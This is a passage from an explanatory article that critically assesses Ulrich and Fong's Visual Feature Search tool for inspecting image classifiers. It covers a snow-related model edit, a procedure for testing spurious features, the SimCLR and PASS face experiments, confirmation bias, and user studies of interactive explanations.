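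Santurkar and colleagues tested the result on real photographs of vehicles in snow that they had collected from Flickr. The edited model made fewer errors across several types of vehicle, while ordinary further training on the same example did not help. They also checked for damage elsewhere and found that accuracy on 246 ImageNet images containing snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a loss of three images.

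Ulrich and Fong highlighted the snowy ground in pictures of vehicles and searched the ImageNet validation set with the original and edited models. The original model's results included snowmobiles, snowplows and other things on snow or ice, while the edited model's included asphalt and several cars. They also searched for the ground under a scooter. The original model returned ice, floors and a tabletop, with no cars or scooters, but four of the edited model's top five results contained cars.

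The searches show that the edit changed how the model represents snow in photographs other than the one with the police van. This was expected, since that change was the edit's explicit target. The error rate on the Flickr photographs, not the searches, is the evidence for whether the model now labels the vehicles correctly. A search from a ski slope would also have helped, since snow is a legitimate clue there and an edit that made the model treat every slope as a road could do harm.

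The snow error was also known before anyone ran these searches. Santurkar and colleagues write that their method is for designers who already know of an unwanted correlation, and VFS was used here to inspect the repair. The tool probably would not have exposed the fault by itself. In the original model, snow matched other snowy and icy surfaces, as it should in a good model. The fault was that snow counted too much towards "snowmobile", which depends on the later layers.

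### A procedure for a suspected spurious feature

Together, the demonstrations support a four-step workflow. For example, a user might suspect that a classifier relies on snow to recognise snowmobiles.

1. **Highlight the suspected feature.** The user marks the snow next to a snowmobile, leaving out the vehicle, and looks at the neighbours. A row of snowmobiles would strengthen the suspicion, and a mixture of ski slopes and huskies would weaken it. Ulrich and Fong took this step, or its equivalent for an object, in all four demonstrations.
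2. **Compare scores across labels.** The user takes the best score from every image in the search dataset and compares images labelled "snowmobile" with the rest. Some difference is almost certain, because snowmobiles are usually on snow. It is more telling to look only at snowy images without a snowmobile, and to compare those that the model mislabels as snowmobiles with those that it gets right. Ulrich and Fong compared labels across the dataset only for the X-rays, and did not sort the images by the model's predictions.
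3. **Repeat with a control region.** The user marks a region of similar size in the same picture, such as the trees. If the trees separate the labels as well as the snow does, the difference may come from something that affects the whole image. The lung was such a control, and the background patches in the wildlife photographs came close to being one.
4. **Alter the image and run the classifier again.** The user replaces the snow with asphalt and sees whether the model still predicts "snowmobile", then puts snow under a car to see whether the label appears. A similar change to the control region shows how much the editing itself disturbs the model. Ulrich and Fong did not take this step in any of the demonstrations.

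The first three steps can reveal a possible spurious feature and help rule out others, but only the fourth tests whether the feature affects the prediction. A user who already strongly suspects a particular feature can skip to the fourth step.

Other researchers have carried out this step on similar models. *Abnormality Detection and Localization in Chest X-Rays using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) mapped how the prediction changed when parts of an X-ray were covered. The maps were concentrated around the heart for patients with cardiomegaly and spread out for normal X-rays. Santurkar and colleagues automated the step for everyday photographs. One model finds every patch of something, such as grass, in a dataset, another changes its appearance, and the classifier then labels the altered images. When they changed the grass, a VGG16 classifier's accuracy on croquet balls fell by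 25%, while its accuracy on collies, a breed of dog, stayed the same.

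## Testing what the results suggest, and how the tool was received

In the 2022 preprint, Ulrich and Fong tested one of the impressions they had gained from VFS, about SimCLR, and found that it was wrong. SimCLR is a method for training a vision model without human labels. It makes two altered copies of each training picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the model to produce similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for copies of other pictures.

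Ulrich and Fong compared searches in a SimCLR model, which is trained without labels, with searches in a supervised model, which is trained on labelled pictures. The matches from SimCLR's last layers looked to them like those from the supervised model's conv4, the group of layers just before conv5. Since a supervised model's late layers tend to respond to whole objects, this suggested that training without labels had left SimCLR's last layers less responsive to whole objects than the supervised model's.

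### One hundred whole-image queries

To check this impression, Ulrich and Fong ran 100 searches with whole pictures as queries, so the choice of region couldn't favour one answer. For each query, they counted how many of SimCLR's top five matches were also in the supervised model's top five, once for conv5 and once for conv4. The two models shared an average of 0.88 matches with conv5 and 0.54 with conv4, the opposite of what the earlier search results had suggested.

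Over 100 queries, that makes 88 shared matches compared with 54. If shared matches were independent, the difference of 34 would have a standard error of about 12, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. This is only a rough guide, because matches for the same query are not independent.

Both averages are low for a maximum of five, but two models can have much in common and still share few of their top five pictures. The ImageNet validation set, the usual search dataset for VFS, has 50 pictures in each of 1,000 classes. If two models both ranked the 50 pictures of the right class above all others, but in unrelated orders, their top fives would share 5 × 5 / 50 = 0.5 pictures on average. If their rankings of all 50,000 pictures were unrelated, the average would be 0.0005.

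Ulrich and Fong also counted how many different ImageNet classes appeared among each query's five matches, and the average was 3.93. This spread across classes leaves more plausible neighbours to choose from, so two models are less likely to return the same ones. Matches from different classes could still look alike to a person. ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for dog breeds, so five terriers could count as five classes.

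The test may have favoured conv5 because a whole-picture search compares two pictures position by position. Conv4 has a finer grid, so a small shift in an object's position lowers the similarity more than it does with conv5. Part of the lower overlap with conv4 may therefore come from the grid rather than from what the features represent. Averaging each feature over the whole grid before comparing pictures would remove this difference.

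Even so, the test was fair, and its results did not support the impression. The 2024 version leaves out the SimCLR comparison, which is the clearest example of how a row of search results can mislead experienced users.

### Matching faces without training on people

PASS is a collection of unlabelled pictures without human faces or body parts. Yuki Asano and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a replacement for ImageNet in self-supervised training, to reduce privacy concerns. Models trained on PASS do as well as ImageNet models on some tasks that involve people, such as estimating a person's pose. Ulrich and Fong used VFS to see how a model trained on PASS represents faces.

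In the 2024 version, Ulrich and Fong compare two ResNet50 models trained with MoCo-v2, another self-supervised method, one on ImageNet and the other on PASS. When they highlighted a face, the PASS model also returned faces, and they write that it "can accurately match" them. An example in the supplement is less convincing, because several of the regions the PASS model returned contain no face. Ulrich and Fong still count this search as a success, because two of the pictures those regions come from have a face elsewhere.

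That is weak evidence. A region beside a face may match because conv5 features carry information from the surrounding picture, but many ImageNet photographs have people in them, so some results will include a face by chance.

In the 2022 preprint, Ulrich and Fong ran 508 face queries through both models and measured how much the matched regions overlapped with boxes marking the true positions of faces. The PASS features matched faces, but less accurately than the ImageNet features at every face size. The 2024 version reports instead that the ImageNet model's similarity scores were generally higher. Scores from different models are hard to compare, so the overlap test is stronger evidence that ImageNet training produced better features for finding faces.

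The overlap scores would be limited even for a model that found every face, because conv5's 7 by 7 grid is coarse. A common way to score overlap is to divide the area two boxes share by the total area they cover. A face 20 pixels wide that fits inside one of the grid's 32-pixel squares can score at most 400 / 1,024, or 0.39. A face 64 pixels wide scores 1 if it fills exactly four squares, but if it is shifted by half a square in both directions, it scores at most 0.44, whichever rectangle of squares is chosen.

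A difference in size between the query face and the matched face lowers the score further, because VFS never resizes the mask. If the query face covers three by three squares and the search correctly finds a face that fills one square, the overlap is 1/9, or 0.11, with the mask centred on the smaller face.

These limits affect both models, so the comparison between them is more informative than the individual scores. But the limits could exaggerate the gap. If the ImageNet model tends to return faces of the same size as the query, it will get higher overlap scores than a model that finds just as many faces of other sizes. Counting the matched regions that overlap a face at all would help separate finding more faces from finding faces of the same size.

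The test doesn't show where the PASS model's ability comes from. The model may have learned from animal faces, or its features for round shapes and smooth textures may be enough. For privacy, the result means that leaving people out of the training data does not prevent a model from picking out faces. However, matching one face to other faces is much easier than recognising a particular person, which the face queries did not test.

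### The warning about confirmation

Ulrich and Fong warn in the preprint that VFS is an exploratory tool and can confirm what a user already believes. They draw on research into attribution heatmaps. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers and found that some methods still produced nearly the same heatmaps. These heatmaps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but they did so even when the model had learned nothing.

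Adebayo later gave an invited talk at XAI in Action, the NeurIPS workshop that accepted VFS, on whether such explanations are faithful to the model.

A user could easily run a similar check with VFS by repeating a search with an untrained copy of the model, whose weights are still random. Even an untrained CNN responds to colours and edges, so a search from a patch of snow might return other white surfaces. If the trained and untrained models return similar rows, the trained model's results are poor evidence of what it has learned. The 2024 paper does not include this check.

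VFS also gives users many chances to find what they expect, because they choose the picture, the region, the layer and the search dataset. Suppose a row of results has a 10% chance of seeming to support a mistaken idea. A user who tries ten unrelated queries then has a 65% chance of seeing at least one such row. Searches take less than a second, so trying ten is little work, and a figure that shows only the most striking row leaves out the other nine.

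In the SimCLR test, Ulrich and Fong turned their impression into a numerical prediction and checked it on 100 queries instead of a few examples. A user with a suspicion about snow could likewise choose the pictures and region size before searching, and write down which result would count against the suspicion. Another person could judge the rows without knowing which model produced them.

The 2024 version rightly advises adding quantitative analysis, but it doesn't mention the danger that users will keep searching until the results agree with what they already believe.

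### Whether interactivity helps users

Ulrich and Fong argue that interactive tools make a model's behaviour easier to interpret, but they report no user study. Fong's group had the means to run one, since Sunnie Kim, Fong and colleagues had developed HIVE, a 2022 framework for testing explanations on people. One of its criteria is whether an explanation helps users tell a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. To test VFS, one could give two groups of researchers the same faulty classifier, let only one group use the tool, and compare how many people in each group find the fault.

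The closest evidence from Fong's own work is *Interactivity x Explainability*, by Indu Panigrahi, Fong and colleagues. They recruited 24 people with varying knowledge of birds and machine learning, all with an academic or research affiliation, for sessions of about 90 minutes. The participants saw a model's bird identifications explained through heatmaps, lists of concepts such as "wings", or image regions learned from training pictures. Each kind of explanation had one static version and three interactive ones.

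| Design | What participants could do | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Move a slider to hide or show parts of the explanation by importance | 12 said it made explanations less overwhelming |
| Overlays | Point at the explanation to see the name or position of a bird part | 18 liked it |
| Counterfactuals | Change parts of the bird and see how the prediction and explanation changed | 20 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning, but 12 found it overwhelming |

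The overlays in this study are pop-up labels, unrelated to Fong's earlier tool, Interactive Similarity Overlays. Participants significantly preferred the labels to static explanations, both in general and for learning about a new species. They also found that the labels made it easier to connect places in the picture with named bird parts.

However, participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the designs. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Because the ratings measured only how well people felt they understood, and the explanations were mock-ups made for the study, the results can't show whether interactivity would help someone predict a real model's mistakes.

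Of the three designs, counterfactuals most resemble a VFS session, because the user changes an input and gets a new explanation. Participants could edit six parts of a bird, with two options for each, making 64 possible pictures. Many found that too much to explore, and 11 struggled to separate the effects of different edits. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and restored it before trying the next. The designers recommend enforcing this habit and limiting the number of options.

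VFS users can paint any region of any picture, so they have far more than 64 options. But VFS ranks its results, and six participants in the bird study valued automatic sorting because it saved them from comparing items by hand. VFS users can also follow the participants' strategy by changing only the region or only the layer between searches. Machine learning researchers may need less guidance than the people in the study, but this is an untested guess.

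Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that interactivity could encourage confirmation bias, with users editing a picture until the explanation fits what they already think. They raise this as a question for future research, not an observed result. Ulrich and Fong had raised nearly the same concern about VFS in 2022.

Another study, *Allowing Humans to Interactively Guide Machines Where to Look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), measured accuracy instead of relying on ratings. It used CHM-Corr, a classifier that labels a new picture by matching its patches to patches of training pictures. The team built an interface, CHM-Corr++, that lets people change how much each part of the picture counts, and tested whether this helped people and the classifier make better decisions together. According to the paper's full title, it "does not always improve" their accuracy. In a post about the paper,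 *CVPRW2024*, Nguyen writes that the team had hoped for better results.

CHM-Corr, like VFS, compares patches across pictures, but it uses the matches to classify the picture, while VFS leaves the model's decision unchanged. Labelling a single picture correctly is also a different task from finding a fault in a model. Neither study tested VFS, but together they give reason to doubt that interactivity alone improves people's judgements, even when they like it.

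### Reviews, proceedings and later use

After the non-archival NeurIPS workshop, VFS appeared in the proceedings of the third workshop on Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) at CVPR. CVF's *The 3rd Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2024) lists 13 papers, including the one by Nguyen and colleagues. Acceptance at two workshops means that reviewers found the work worth discussing, but workshops have a lower bar than the main conferences, and acceptance doesn't show whether the tool helps people find faults.

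The workshop also had close ties to Fong's research group. CVPR's *The 2nd Explainable AI for Computer Vision (XAI4CV) Workshop* (2023) lists Fong as one of six organisers of the previous year's edition. For 2024, CVPR names Panigrahi as the contact. Panigrahi was a member of Fong's group, and the VFS paper thanks Panigrahi for discussions or feedback. It is unclear whether Fong helped to organise the 2024 edition. Such overlaps are common in a small field and do not suggest an unfair review, but they make the acceptance less independent evidence of wider interest.

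The reviewers' opinions do not appear to be public. The NeurIPS listing has only the abstract, and the CVPR proceedings include the paper and its supplement but no reviews. It is also unclear how often other researchers have cited VFS or used it in their work.

The code is on GitHub, with instructions for running the tool on a local computer and sample notebooks for Google Colab, an online service for running Python. It relies on PyTorch and other software that has changed since 2024, so the notebooks may need updating. Someone considering VFS for a new model could check whether the software still works by running a sample notebook unchanged before preparing their own features.
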